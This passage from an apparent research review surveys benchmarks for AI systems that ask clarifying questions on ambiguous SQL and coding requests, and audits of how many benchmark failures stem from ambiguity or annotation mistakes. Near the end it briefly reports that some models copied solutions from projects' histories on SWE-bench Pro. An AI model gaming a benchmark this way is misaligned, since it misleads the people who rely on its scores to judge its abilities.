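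The researchers next told the model how many questions to ask. Accuracy on BIRD-Lite rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. When the model was told to ask ten, an average of 4.8 questions per task matched an annotated ambiguity, 2.9 were about matters the annotators hadn't considered critical, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. About half the questions were wasted by this standard, compared with a minority when the model was told to ask two.

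They also tried asking the model to write a ranked list of questions before the conversation. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3, usually because a few answers made it confident enough to write the query. Their own method, PlanPool, keeps the list outside the model's text and blocks the final query until the list is empty. The model can ask the next question, add a new one or drop one that no longer matters.

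One BIRD-Lite task shows how this works. The user wants to rank museum artifacts by their need for urgent care. After exploring the database, the model lists five questions:

1. It asks which score to use. The user wants the Conservation Priority Index (CPI), not the vulnerability score that the model had suggested.
2. The model drops a question about environmental risk, which matters only for the vulnerability score.
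3. It asks whether a column called ConservePriorityScore contains the CPI. The user says no and names the ratings that go into the calculation.
4. The model adds a question about the exact formula, and the user supplies it.
5. The last two questions settle which column gives the historical era and how to sort the list. The query then passes.

The table compares PlanPool with three alternatives. In the first, the model decides freely when to ask. In the second, self-reflection, it checks its finished query for unverified assumptions before submitting. In the third, it writes a plan but doesn't have to follow it. All figures except the number of questions are percentages, and the "wrong after asking everything" column is calculated from the other results.

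| Method | Correct | Grounded success | Ungrounded success | Silent failure | Wrong after asking everything | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-Lite: free choice | 74.3 | 33.9 | 40.4 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| BIRD-Lite: self-reflection | 77.2 | 35.7 | 41.5 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| BIRD-Lite: written plan | 79.5 | 42.1 | 37.4 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| BIRD-Lite: PlanPool | 81.3 | 49.1 | 32.2 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
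| BIRD-Full: free choice | 67.1 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| BIRD-Full: self-reflection | 70.7 | 33.8 | 36.9 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| BIRD-Full: written plan | 69.8 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 2.9 |
| BIRD-Full: PlanPool | 67.1 | 48.0 | 19.1 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 3.6 |

PlanPool had the highest grounded success on both sets and on Spider, where it reached 70.7%, compared with 58.9% for free choice. On BIRD-Full, however, self-reflection gave more correct answers, leading by 3.6 points, or about 8 tasks. PlanPool's lead in grounded success was about 32 tasks. For more than half of its correct answers, self-reflection had failed to ask about at least one ambiguity.

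PlanPool also gave no more correct answers on BIRD-Full than free choice. It cut silent failures by more than half, but the share of tasks it failed after asking about everything rose from 13.8% to 24.5%. The same model had solved all these tasks when given the answers in advance, so it's surprising that asking for them didn't help more. One possible reason is that an ambiguity counts as covered once the system asks about it, even if the reply leaves something out. The filter may also have kept some tasks that the model had solved by luck and couldn't solve again.

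A system that guesses what an ambiguous request means may satisfy one user but return the wrong table to another who means something else by the same request. Execution accuracy can't expose this risk in BIRD-Interact, which has one intended reading per task, so grounded success is a useful addition. ARCS exposes the risk more directly by testing the same question with different intended readings.

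Grounded success also favours systems that ask more, because an extra question lowers the score only if the result becomes wrong. Forcing ten questions gave the highest accuracy on BIRD-Lite, 7.6 points above PlanPool. The argument for PlanPool's 4.2 questions therefore depends on how much each extra question burdens the user.

### Clarifying programming tasks

HumanEvalComm was an early benchmark for clarifying flawed programming problems. Ambig-SWE is a similar benchmark for repository issues, in which a simulated issue reporter answers the system's questions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *ClarifyCodeBench* that HumanEvalComm doesn't record which specific ambiguity each problem contains, so it can't show which ones a model missed.

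They built their own benchmark from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems with hidden tests. Two PhD students deleted one to three pieces of necessary information from each problem without adding or rewriting anything. For each deletion, they wrote one key question and took its answer from the deleted text. The 419 tasks leave open, for example, whether a range includes its endpoints, how to break ties, or what to return when there is no solution.

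The tests check the final program, and two further scores assess the questions. The Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR) gives more credit for asking key questions early:

```
TKQR = [ Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1) ]
```

Here hᵢ is 1 if question i matches a key question that the system hasn't asked yet, and 0 otherwise. The upper sum covers all n questions, and the lower sum covers the first min(n, K), where K is the number of key questions. If a task has two key questions and the system asks an irrelevant question before asking both of them, it scores 0.69.

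But a system that asks one of three key questions and then stops gets a perfect TKQR of 1, because the lower sum also stops after one question. The second score, Optimal Round Adherence (ORA), is meant to catch this. It compares the number of rounds with the ideal number, which is one per key question plus a final round for writing the program. ORA is 1 at the ideal number and falls to 0.5 when the number of rounds is too high or too low by half the ideal. The system that stopped early used two rounds, one for its question and one for the program, when the ideal was four, so its ORA is 0.5.

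Fang and colleagues compared six models under four conditions:

- Complete: the model gets the original problem.
- Ambiguous: it gets the shortened problem and can't ask anything.
- Interactive: it gets the shortened problem and can ask questions.
- Oracle: it gets the shortened problem along with all the key questions and their answers.

Every model solved far fewer problems in the ambiguous condition than in the complete one. Letting models ask questions recovered part of the loss, and the oracle answers recovered more. Models still did slightly worse in the oracle condition than with the complete problem, even though both contain the same information, so receiving requirements as a conversation may slightly reduce performance. The gap between the interactive and oracle conditions is more useful for judging clarification, because it measures what the models lost by not asking the right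 questions.

### Asking only what would change the program

In a second paper, *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to separate useful questions from distractions by checking whether the answer would change what the program does. Liang and colleagues proposed much the same rule for SQL. CONTRA applies it in five steps:

1. A model generates many possible questions, each with two plausible answers.
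2. It removes questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on the first answer and three based on the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree with each other but the groups give different outputs.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time and reconsiders the list after each answer.

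For the request to remove duplicates from a list, the two answers could be "keep one copy of each number" and "drop every number that repeats". Given 1, 2, 2, 3, programs written for the first answer would return 1, 2, 3 and those written for the second would return 1, 3, so the question is worth asking. Writing three programs for each answer reduces the chance that a bug in one program is mistaken for a different reading of the request.

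The researchers tested four models on ClarifyCodeBench's ambiguous tasks and on 80 clear ones, with a limit of five questions per task. Precision is the share of questions that matched a new key question, and recall is the share of key questions that the system asked. The table gives average percentages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask or write code | 41.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
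| Ask-or-Assume, with a second agent checking for ambiguity | 33.0 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| ClarifyGPT, with questions based on disagreement between programs | 16.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| CONTRA | 45.4 | 38.0 | 41.2 |

CONTRA asked about twice as many of the key questions as the simple prompt and had slightly higher precision. The comparison with ClarifyGPT supports linking each question to specific answers. ClarifyGPT samples programs from the original request and looks for differences, but programs can also differ because one has a bug. In a test with GPT-5-mini, removing CONTRA's program comparison lowered precision from 36.2% to 28.0% and raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%, so this step also rejects some questions that the annotators considered important.

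CONTRA still missed 62% of the key questions. It also needs six programs for every question it checks, which is manageable for a short programming puzzle but could take a lot of compute for a large software project.

### Requests based on freelance jobs

Removing a sentence from a programming puzzle leaves a clear gap with a known answer, but client requests can leave out much more. *SWE-Clar* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, contains 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra analysed the original requests and the conversations between clients and freelancers to identify the important requirements. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked that the tasks, questions and tests were consistent.

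The system begins with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client that has the full requirements. A second model, the supervisor, checks every reply for accuracy and for details the system didn't ask for. When the questioning ends, the researchers make two copies of the conversation. In one, the system builds the software without further help and passes only if every acceptance test succeeds. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants. Because the copies are separate, these questions can't reveal a missed requirement before the system writes the software.

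| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Score on requirement questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0 | 84.3 |

Among the nine models tested, those that understood the requirements better tended to pass more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89. Stronger models may simply be better at both, so this doesn't show that better questions caused the higher pass rates. The gap between the two columns is also less meaningful than it looks, because a single error can make a project fail, while the requirement score is an average that includes partial credit.

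SWE-Clar's requirements are more realistic than requirements that were deliberately deleted, because they come from conversations with paying clients. The top ranking is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the three models overlap widely and GPT-6 Astra helped identify the requirements it was then tested on.

### Simulated users and people

Simulated users are more patient and consistent than most people. They reply to every permitted question, don't change their minds and know exactly what they want. A real manager who asks for the artifacts in need of urgent care might never have thought about how to calculate a score. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with only a vague goal, but defend giving their simulator the reference query as a practical way to get reliable answers.

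BIRD-Interact's limits on questions partly account for users' limited patience, but they can't reproduce a user who misunderstands a question, gives a wrong answer or discovers a preference only after seeing the data. The limits also depend on the number of annotated ambiguities, which a system wouldn't know in ordinary use. The benchmark's instructions also push hard for questions, warning in capital letters that a system that misunderstands the user will cost the company millions and be fired. Such tests can show whether a system is able to clarify a request, but not how often it would do so without being told to.

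Huo and colleagues compared their two-stage GPT-4o simulator with human experts, who took the user's place in conversations with seven models on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with the two-stage simulator, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary GPT-4o simulator. This is encouraging evidence that the two-stage simulator ranks models much as an expert would. But with only seven models, the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.98, and the two simulators' intervals overlap. A high correlation also doesn't show that the success rates themselves were similar, because one set could be much higher than the other. And a comparison with experts provides little evidence about office workers who don't know SQL, the people text-to-SQL is supposed to help.

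### The annotators' list of questions

Grading a system's questions against an annotated list can repeat the problem of a single reference answer, because two competent annotators could easily produce different lists. In the museum task, the model sensibly asked which column held the historical era. The answer affected the query, but the question didn't match any of the three annotated ambiguities. Systems lose precision on ClarifyCodeBench for asking such questions, which Li, Gong and colleagues count as non-critical.

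The usual reply is that the final result matters more than the annotated list. BIRD-Interact, ARCS and SWE-Clar all test the finished query or program, whichever questions the system asked. BIRD-Interact's simulator can also use the reference query to answer questions beyond the list, and SWE-Clar's can use the full requirements. I think this largely answers the objection for overall success rates, but not for grounded success, TKQR or CONTRA's precision, which all depend on the annotators' choices. These measures are better for finding out why a system failed than for ranking systems that ask different but reasonable questions.

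### Answers that contain the solution

A truthful answer can also give the system much of the query it is supposed to write. In the museum task, the simulated user supplied the whole CPI formula, including how to combine the ratings and convert the artifact's condition into a number. The formula makes up most of the final query. The simulator's LOC class goes further by letting the system ask about a column or sorting rule and get a reply drawn from the reference query. Some of the improvement from two questions to ten may therefore come from learning how to write the SQL, not just from learning what the user wants.

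This is arguably how clarification should work in some cases. If a museum has its own formula, somebody has to provide it, and turning it into a working query still takes skill. The objection applies less to ClarifyCodeBench because its prepared answers contain only text that the annotators deleted. A system that receives all the answers has no more information than one given the original problem.

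BIRD-Interact's simulator has no such limit, because a fragment of a query can contain technical choices that few users could explain. Researchers could measure how much this matters by having the simulator refuse questions that someone who knows the subject but not SQL couldn't answer. If scores with ten questions stayed close to 88.9%, the gain would come mainly from understanding the user.

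## How many marked failures come from ambiguity

Rewriting questions, running a judge, listing readings and questioning the user are worth the effort only if ambiguity decides a fair number of scores. A verifier can reject a good query because the question is ambiguous and the reference answer is right on a different reading from the one the system chose, or because an annotation mistake makes the reference answer wrong on every sensible reading. Supporters of all four views can agree that annotation mistakes should simply be corrected, and they disagree only about ambiguity.

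Researchers who have audited the benchmarks agree that faults are common. It is much less clear how many of these faults are ambiguous questions, or how many marked failures those questions cause.

### Faults in BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set. They also audited the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public reference queries. Their team worked in three steps:

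1. An AI agent running on OpenAI's o3 tested each reference answer by querying the database, for up to 30 rounds. It then wrote a report on whether the question was ambiguous and whether the reference query was correct.
2. Two researchers independently checked every report of a fault, and all four members of the team discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 reports for BIRD and 70 of its 79 for Spider.
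3. The team looked for the same faults in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added faults that SQL experts at Arcwise had listed in an earlier audit.

They found 263 faulty BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 faulty Spider questions (62.8%). The table shows how many had each type of fault, with examples from BIRD.

| Fault | Example | BIRD, of 263 | Spider, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
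| The query doesn't do what the question says | The question excludes the limits of a range, but BETWEEN includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the data or schema | An event has several budget rows, but the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator got the subject wrong | A note equates grades 1 to 12 with K-12, which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

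The counts add up to more than the number of faulty questions because one question can have several faults. For example, one BIRD question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest third lap. The reference query sorts lap times as text, so it would treat 11 minutes as faster than 2 minutes, which is wrong however the question is read. The question also doesn't specify the year of the race or whether to return the driver's name or ID.

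The totals limit how many questions can have ambiguity as their only fault. In BIRD Mini-Dev, the other three types of fault occur 257 times among 263 faulty questions, so between 6 and 78 questions are purely ambiguous, or 1% to 16% of all questions. The same calculation gives 0% to 15% for the Spider questions.

The upper limits also depend on a broad definition of ambiguity, because Jin and Zhu include unclear output formats. In seven of the 18 ambiguous Spider questions, the reference query removes quotation marks from the results. No reasonable person would read the question as a request to do this, so it is a hidden requirement more than a second reading. Without these seven, 9% of the Spider questions are ambiguous.

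### Scores after correction

To see how much the faults affect scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random items from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 notes, often more than one per item. They then ran 16 systems from BIRD's public ranking on both versions.

On the corrected sample, scores rose for 12 systems and fell for four. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to 5th, while OpenSearch-SQL dropped from 2nd to 11th. With only 100 questions, a few answers can move a system several places. But the original sample ranked the systems much as the full development set did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between the original and corrected samples was only 0.32.

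CHESS's results roughly separate annotation mistakes from unclear wording. It failed 38 of the original questions and passed 26 of those after the corrections. For 12 of the 26, the team had changed only the reference query, and 11 of CHESS's original queries matched the new reference, so those 11 were clear false negatives caused by annotation mistakes. For the other 14, the team had changed the reference query and also the question or its note. Unclear questions therefore explain at most 14 of CHESS's 38 failures, and probably fewer, because some of these changes corrected wrong notes.

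CHESS gained more than any other system, so its figures aren't typical. CodeS-15B failed 44 of the original questions and passed nine of those after correction. Six of the nine needed only a new reference query. For both systems, correcting the text alone never turned a failure into a pass, although at most seven of the 100 questions had only their text corrected.

Unclear text does seem to affect how systems rank. Jin and Zhu also made a version of the sample in which people corrected only the reference queries. The ranking on that version had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected sample. Jin and Zhu attribute the difference to the ambiguity and wrong domain knowledge left in the text, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two problems.

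### A lower count on BIRD

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) found less ambiguity in the same benchmark. Two PhD students reviewed 298 questions from BIRD's development set, and two professors decided the cases on which the students disagreed. The reviewers judged 166 questions faulty, of which 134 had an incorrect query and only 14, or 8%, were ambiguous. One of the 14 asks which active district has the highest average score in reading. "Average score" could mean one school's figure or the average across all the schools in a district.

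The 8% is probably too low for BIRD as a whole because the researchers added questions whose failures were bound to come mostly from plain mistakes. They combined 200 questions drawn at random with 109 for which BIRD's maintainers had later changed the reference query but not the question or note, and the two groups partly overlapped. But even if all 14 ambiguous questions came from the random sample, they would make up only 7% of it, less than half of Jin and Zhu's upper limit of 16%.

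Much of the remaining difference could come from labelling. Zhou and colleagues gave each faulty question a single label, so a question like the Grand Prix one might count only as an incorrect query. They used a separate label, inconsistent data, for "How many posts were created on 21st July, 2010?", because two tables record creation dates and give different counts. Jin and Zhu labelled "doctor's diagnosis" ambiguous for much the same reason. Another label covers questions with false assumptions, such as one about "the human superhero who is 185 cm tall" when the database has several. Counting every question with either of these two labels as ambiguous would raise the total from 14 to 29.

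The software that Zhou and colleagues built, also called SALUS, looks for faulty items without human reviewers. Four language models write queries for each question, and SALUS compares the queries with the reference and with one another. It flagged 37.2% of BIRD's revised development set, released in November 2025. Since some flags are wrong and some faults go undetected, Zhou and colleagues adjusted the figure with a hand-checked sample:

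```
true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)
          = (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09)
          ≈ 0.37
```

The corrections almost cancel out, leaving an estimate of 37%. SALUS flagged all 14 ambiguous questions that the reviewers had found, probably because the models interpreted them differently. But it only labels items as faulty or not, so the 37% includes both ambiguity and mistakes.

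### Ambiguity among the passes

An ambiguous question doesn't always cause a failure. The system may choose the same reading as the annotator, or the two readings may give the same result on the stored data. In *SPOTIT*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) searched for the second kind of case using formal verification, which uses logic to check how two programs behave on many possible inputs at once.

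Their tool, SpotIt, translates the system's query, the reference query and the condition "the two results differ" into a logical formula. A solver then looks for a small database that makes the formula true. For example, if one query selects ids above 1 and the other selects ids above 2, a table with a single row whose id is 2 makes the results differ. SpotIt starts with one row per table and goes up to five. When it finds such a database, it runs both queries on it to confirm that the results differ.

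Klopfenstein and colleagues used SpotIt to recheck BIRD answers that had passed the official check. CSC-SQL-32B's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8% because 207 of its passing queries gave a different result from the reference query on some other database. The researchers examined a random sample of 50 such queries by hand. The question was ambiguous in five cases, the model's query was wrong in 13, and the reference query was wrong in more than half.

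One ambiguous question asks how many male patients "underwent testing" between 1995 and 1997, were later diagnosed with Behcet disease and didn't stay in hospital. One query counts patients, and another counts examinations, so the second counts a patient with two examinations twice. Both return 2 on BIRD's data. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both, since someone studying the hospital's workload might want the number of examinations.

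With only five cases out of 50, the 95% interval is wide, running from about 4% to 21%. ROSE's judge also attributed roughly 10% of its disagreements with execution accuracy to ambiguity, but those were mostly answers that had failed on execution accuracy. SpotIt's sample contains only answers that had passed, so it can't be used to estimate how many marked failures come from ambiguity. It suggests that faulty references outnumber ambiguous questions among the passes too.

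The researchers also found 36 questions on which all ten systems they tested passed the official check but differed from the reference on another database. The reference was wrong for 31 of these questions, and only three were ambiguous. The researchers suspect that the reference is often wrong when most systems disagree with it. CSC-SQL failed the official check on 294 questions that at least eight of the other nine systems also failed. If most of those references are wrong, even a perfect system couldn't score much above 80% on BIRD. But systems can also fail the same question because it is hard, so someone would have to check these references before relying on that limit.

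### Tests that require unstated details

For code, the figures are higher, but they mostly measure something broader than ambiguity. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overspecified tests, which can reject a correct program because it differs from the original fix in some detail that the task description leaves open. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task description and its tests. The models had to imagine several competent developers who each write a correct fix without seeing the tests, and decide whether every such fix would pass. They answered on a scale from 1 to 4:

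1. The tests check what the description states.
2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer.
3. The tests accept only one of several valid results, such as one exact error message.
4. The tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function.

A task counted as overspecified if both models gave it a 3 or 4. On held-out validation tasks, this rule caught 100 of the 112 tasks that earlier human audits had marked as overspecified. It wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 tasks that annotators had rated fine and almost all top systems had solved. The rule therefore works well on clear cases, but the validation tasks included few borderline ones.

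The two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The top 30 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks are also harder, but the gap remains among tasks of similar difficulty:

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Flagged (%) | Flagged tasks solved (%) | Other tasks solved (%) |
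|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13 | 41 | 93 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25 | 32 | 85 |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58 | 16 | 68 |

The average top submission failed about 128 tasks. Roughly 81 of these, or nearly two-thirds, were flagged as having tests that might reject a correct program. Not every failed program was correct, so Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by loosening the tests.

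They took 2,186 failed patches for flagged tasks, leaving out any patch that had also broken existing behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests to remove requirements that the description leaves open. The edited tests still had to reject the unrepaired code, accept the original fix and accept the patches that had already passed. Of the failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the edited tests. These patches make up about 35% of all the failures by the 30 submissions across flagged and unflagged tasks.

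Looser tests also let wrong patches through, so 35% is an upper limit. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu told the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. In four of the five tasks behind most of these passes, the patches they inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. If loosening lets wrong patches through at the same rate on flagged tasks, overspecified tests would account for about 18% of all failures. This estimate is rough because the two groups of tasks differ in difficulty and in how much of the tests the model changed.

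### Which of these tests involve a second reading

Three of Aggarwal and Hu's examples show why overspecified tests and ambiguous requests aren't the same thing.

- In one Django task, a date widget crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the text "0-0-0" for such input, but the report doesn't specify what to return. A fix that returns the submitted values is just as defensible, so the request leaves the behaviour open.
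- In another, a form field should have a maximum length in its HTML. The test accepts the number 255 but not the text '255', even though both produce the same HTML. The request has one reading, and the test rejects one way of implementing it.
- Someone asks the makers of Pylint, a code checker, to follow a standard that puts data in ~/.local/share. The test requires the cache directory instead. This contradicts the request, so it is closer to an annotation mistake, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it.

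Only the Django date task clearly involves ambiguity. In SWE-bench Verified, 78 tasks (16%) received a score of 3, which comes closest to ambiguity because it concerns results that a user can see. But that score also covers tests for an exact error message. A user who asks for "a clear error" would usually accept any sensible wording, just as the BIRD user who asked for any two papers would accept any pair. A task with a score of 4 can also leave visible behaviour open, so the number of ambiguous tasks could be higher or lower than 78.

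Aggarwal and Hu's judges also couldn't see the project's code, so some flagged tasks may be clear to a system that can.

### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI's 2026 audits of the same two benchmarks also group different faults together. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve. According to Aggarwal and Hu, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct programs. That is more than twice Aggarwal and Hu's own figure of 23%, but OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a strong model had struggled with. The 16% given earlier for the whole benchmark is based on the assumption that all the unexamined tasks are sound.

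For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI ran an automated pipeline on models' attempts, records of their failures and information about each task. Aggarwal and Hu report that the pipeline flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human annotators flagged 34.1%. The news site The Decoder describes the broken tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. Only the vague ones are clearly ambiguous, so the overall estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken is not an estimate of how many are ambiguous.

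A broken task doesn't always produce a failure either. OpenAI notes that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the annotators were right that 34.1% of the tasks were broken, only 65.9% were sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. It may have guessed the unstated details, remembered them from training or benefited from weak tests. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

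### When stricter tests turn ambiguity into failure

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding programs that had passed their benchmark's tests. It distinguishes insufficient tests, which fail to check something the request clearly requires, from underspecified prompts, which only hint at some behaviour and leave a programmer unsure whether to include it.

One underspecified prompt comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. The program must save its output to the file whose path follows a colon, as in csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv. The prompt doesn't specify what to do if the file's own name contains a colon. The reference program handles such names, but many of the systems' programs don't, and no official test covers this case.

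Yao and colleagues' auditing tool, TestJack, uses one AI agent to look for requirements that a passing program may have missed and write a test for each. The reference program must pass the new test and the audited program must fail it. A second agent decides whether the prompt requires the tested behaviour. Across five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing programs, or 34.4%. Yao and colleagues try to exclude failures caused by underspecified prompts, so this count mainly measures how often weak tests let incorrect programs pass.

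A cheaper version of TestJack doesn't do that second check on every program. It writes tests after examining a few programs, then runs them on all the others for the same task. On DeepSWE it rejected 1,822 programs that had passed the official tests, and the full audit agreed with only about half of these rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts. If they are right, most of the roughly 920 programs in dispute were rejected because they handled a detail the prompt left open differently from the reference. The official tests avoided this problem only because they didn't check that detail. The number of failures caused by ambiguity therefore depends on how thorough the tests are as well as how clear the requests are.

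### Why the rates differ

Different definitions explain much of the variation, as the labels in the two BIRD audits show. For SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu cite another check, PAIChecker, which found that the original code change doesn't match the problem report in 13.6% of tasks. That figure and their own 23% could both be right, because they measure different faults.

The choice of judge also matters. Zhou and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 86% of the questions before the professors stepped in. In Aggarwal and Hu's validation, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 18% of the tasks that people had rated fine, while Claude flagged 4%. Jin and Zhu's reviewers read an AI agent's argument for each fault before deciding. This helps them notice real problems, but it can also make a second reading seem more natural than it would have at first sight. The team may also have missed some ambiguity, because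 it didn't fully review every question that the agent had passed.

Task selection has the largest effect on the fault rate in the code audits. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them solved. The fault rate will therefore be much higher in an audit of the hardest tasks than in an audit of the whole benchmark.

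For the same reason, ambiguity causes a larger share of failures as systems improve. Suppose a benchmark has 84 clear questions and 16 ambiguous ones, and every system picks the author's reading on half of the ambiguous ones. Each system then fails 8 questions because of ambiguity. A system that also fails 42 of the clear questions has 50 failures, 16% of them from ambiguity. A system that fails only 4 clear questions has 12 failures, 67% of them from ambiguity. Ambiguity could therefore be a minor problem for most systems on a benchmark and still decide the top of its ranking.

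For text-to-SQL, I think annotation mistakes are a larger problem than ambiguity. They outnumber ambiguous questions in both BIRD audits and in SpotIt's sample, and they explain most of the clear false negatives. Ambiguity could still affect up to about one BIRD question in six, which is more than enough to change the order of the leading systems. For code, the audits show that tests often reject valid programs, but not how often an ambiguous request is the cause.

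### Requests from real users

None of the text-to-SQL audits sampled questions that people had typed into a working system. BIRD's annotators wrote its questions for the benchmark, which could make them clearer than real users' questions. But real users' questions also come with context that benchmarks usually leave out, such as an office's shared definition of "revenue".

Research on clarification doesn't show how many marked failures come from ambiguity either, because ARCS and BIRD-Interact contain only requests that their researchers selected for being ambiguous or rewrote to make them ambiguous.

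The evidence for code is better because SWE-bench's problem reports come from real projects, and OpenAI's developers flagged 38.3% of them as underspecified. But the reports' writers were addressing maintainers who knew the project and could reply with questions. The benchmark also includes only reports that led to a fix with tests. The 38.3% is therefore reasonable evidence that real requests often leave things out, but it isn't a rate for all requests to coding assistants. Even less is known about questions to databases.

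### What would settle the dispute

Existing data could answer part of the question with little extra work. Jin and Zhu released two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. The first corrects only the reference queries and leaves the ambiguities in place, while the second also clarifies the questions and notes. Running the same systems on both would show how many failures disappear when the text becomes clear. Researchers would need to separate the effect of the clarified questions from that of the corrected notes, since the second version changes both.

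A full answer needs a random sample of real questions, with the users' permission, and several people who know the organisation and can write SQL. Each person would write a query for every question without seeing the others' queries or any system's answer. The researchers would run the queries on the real data and on altered copies, so that different readings wouldn't give the same results by accident. Whenever results differed, the writers would explain their readings to one another. A query that its writer withdrew would count as a mistake. If the group accepted both readings, the question would count as ambiguous, and the original user could say which reading they had meant.

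Two writers per question would be too few. If one person in five naturally chooses the less common reading, two writers will produce both readings only 32% of the time, compared with 67% for five writers and 89% for ten. With 500 questions, an ambiguity rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 7%.

The researchers could then mark several systems against one writer's queries and sort the failures. A failed answer that matched another accepted reading would be a failure due to ambiguity. If the reference was one of the withdrawn queries and the answer matched an accepted reading, the annotator would be at fault. The researchers would quickly check the remaining failures for readings that none of the writers had thought of, and count any failures not explained by such a reading as the system's own errors.

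The same method would work for code but would cost more. Aggarwal and Hu's judges had to imagine several developers who each fix a problem without seeing the tests. Researchers could hire real developers to do this for a random set of tasks, review their fixes and run the hidden tests on every fix.

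## Whether models can recognise a second reading

A system can list the readings of a request, or ask which one the user meant, only if it has found more than one. Many of the tests described so far tell the system to look for ambiguity, but most users don't. A system that answers on one reading may have missed a second, or may have found it and chosen the likelier one without mentioning the other. The output looks the same in both cases. The first problem requires better training or a better search, but telling the system that it can ask could be enough to fix the second.

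### Detection by disagreement

The usual way to detect ambiguity in code requests is to see whether a model contradicts itself. ClarifyGPT, which CONTRA outperformed in the tests described earlier, works like this:

1. A model writes several programs for the same request.
2. The system runs all the programs on the same inputs.
3. It groups together the programs that return the same output on every input.
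4. If there is more than one group, it asks the user a question based on the difference. If there is only one, it returns a program from that group without asking.

The method needs no training and no list of known ambiguities, but it assumes that a model will sometimes write a program for each reading.

Orchid, the benchmark that supplied the digits and duplicates examples, gives this assumption some support. Yang and colleagues took 1,304 Python tasks from HumanEval+, an expanded HumanEval, and from BigCodeBench. They made four ambiguous versions of each task, one for each kind of ambiguity:

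- Lexical: a word has several meanings. A "pattern" to look for in a list of strings could be an exact piece of text or a regular expression, which can match many different strings.
- Syntactic: the grammar allows several structures. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the word "it" could mean the sorted list or the original one.
- Semantic: a whole phrase has several meanings, as "remove duplicate occurrences" does.
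- Vagueness: the request leaves out a detail, such as which digits to multiply.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the new versions. People checked all 1,312 versions of 328 tasks, but the other 3,904 versions went through only the automatic screening.

Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, then wrote five programs for each request. Each program was run against the original tests, so it could pass only if it followed the original reading. The average success rate for a single attempt fell by 7.2 percentage points. GPT-4 accounts for about half of this drop, and the other five models lost an average of 4.2 points. GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points on BigCodeBench whatever the kind of ambiguity, but only 4 to 13 points on HumanEval+. Such a uniform loss suggests that something besides ambiguity, perhaps a formatting fault, affected its BigCodeBench results.

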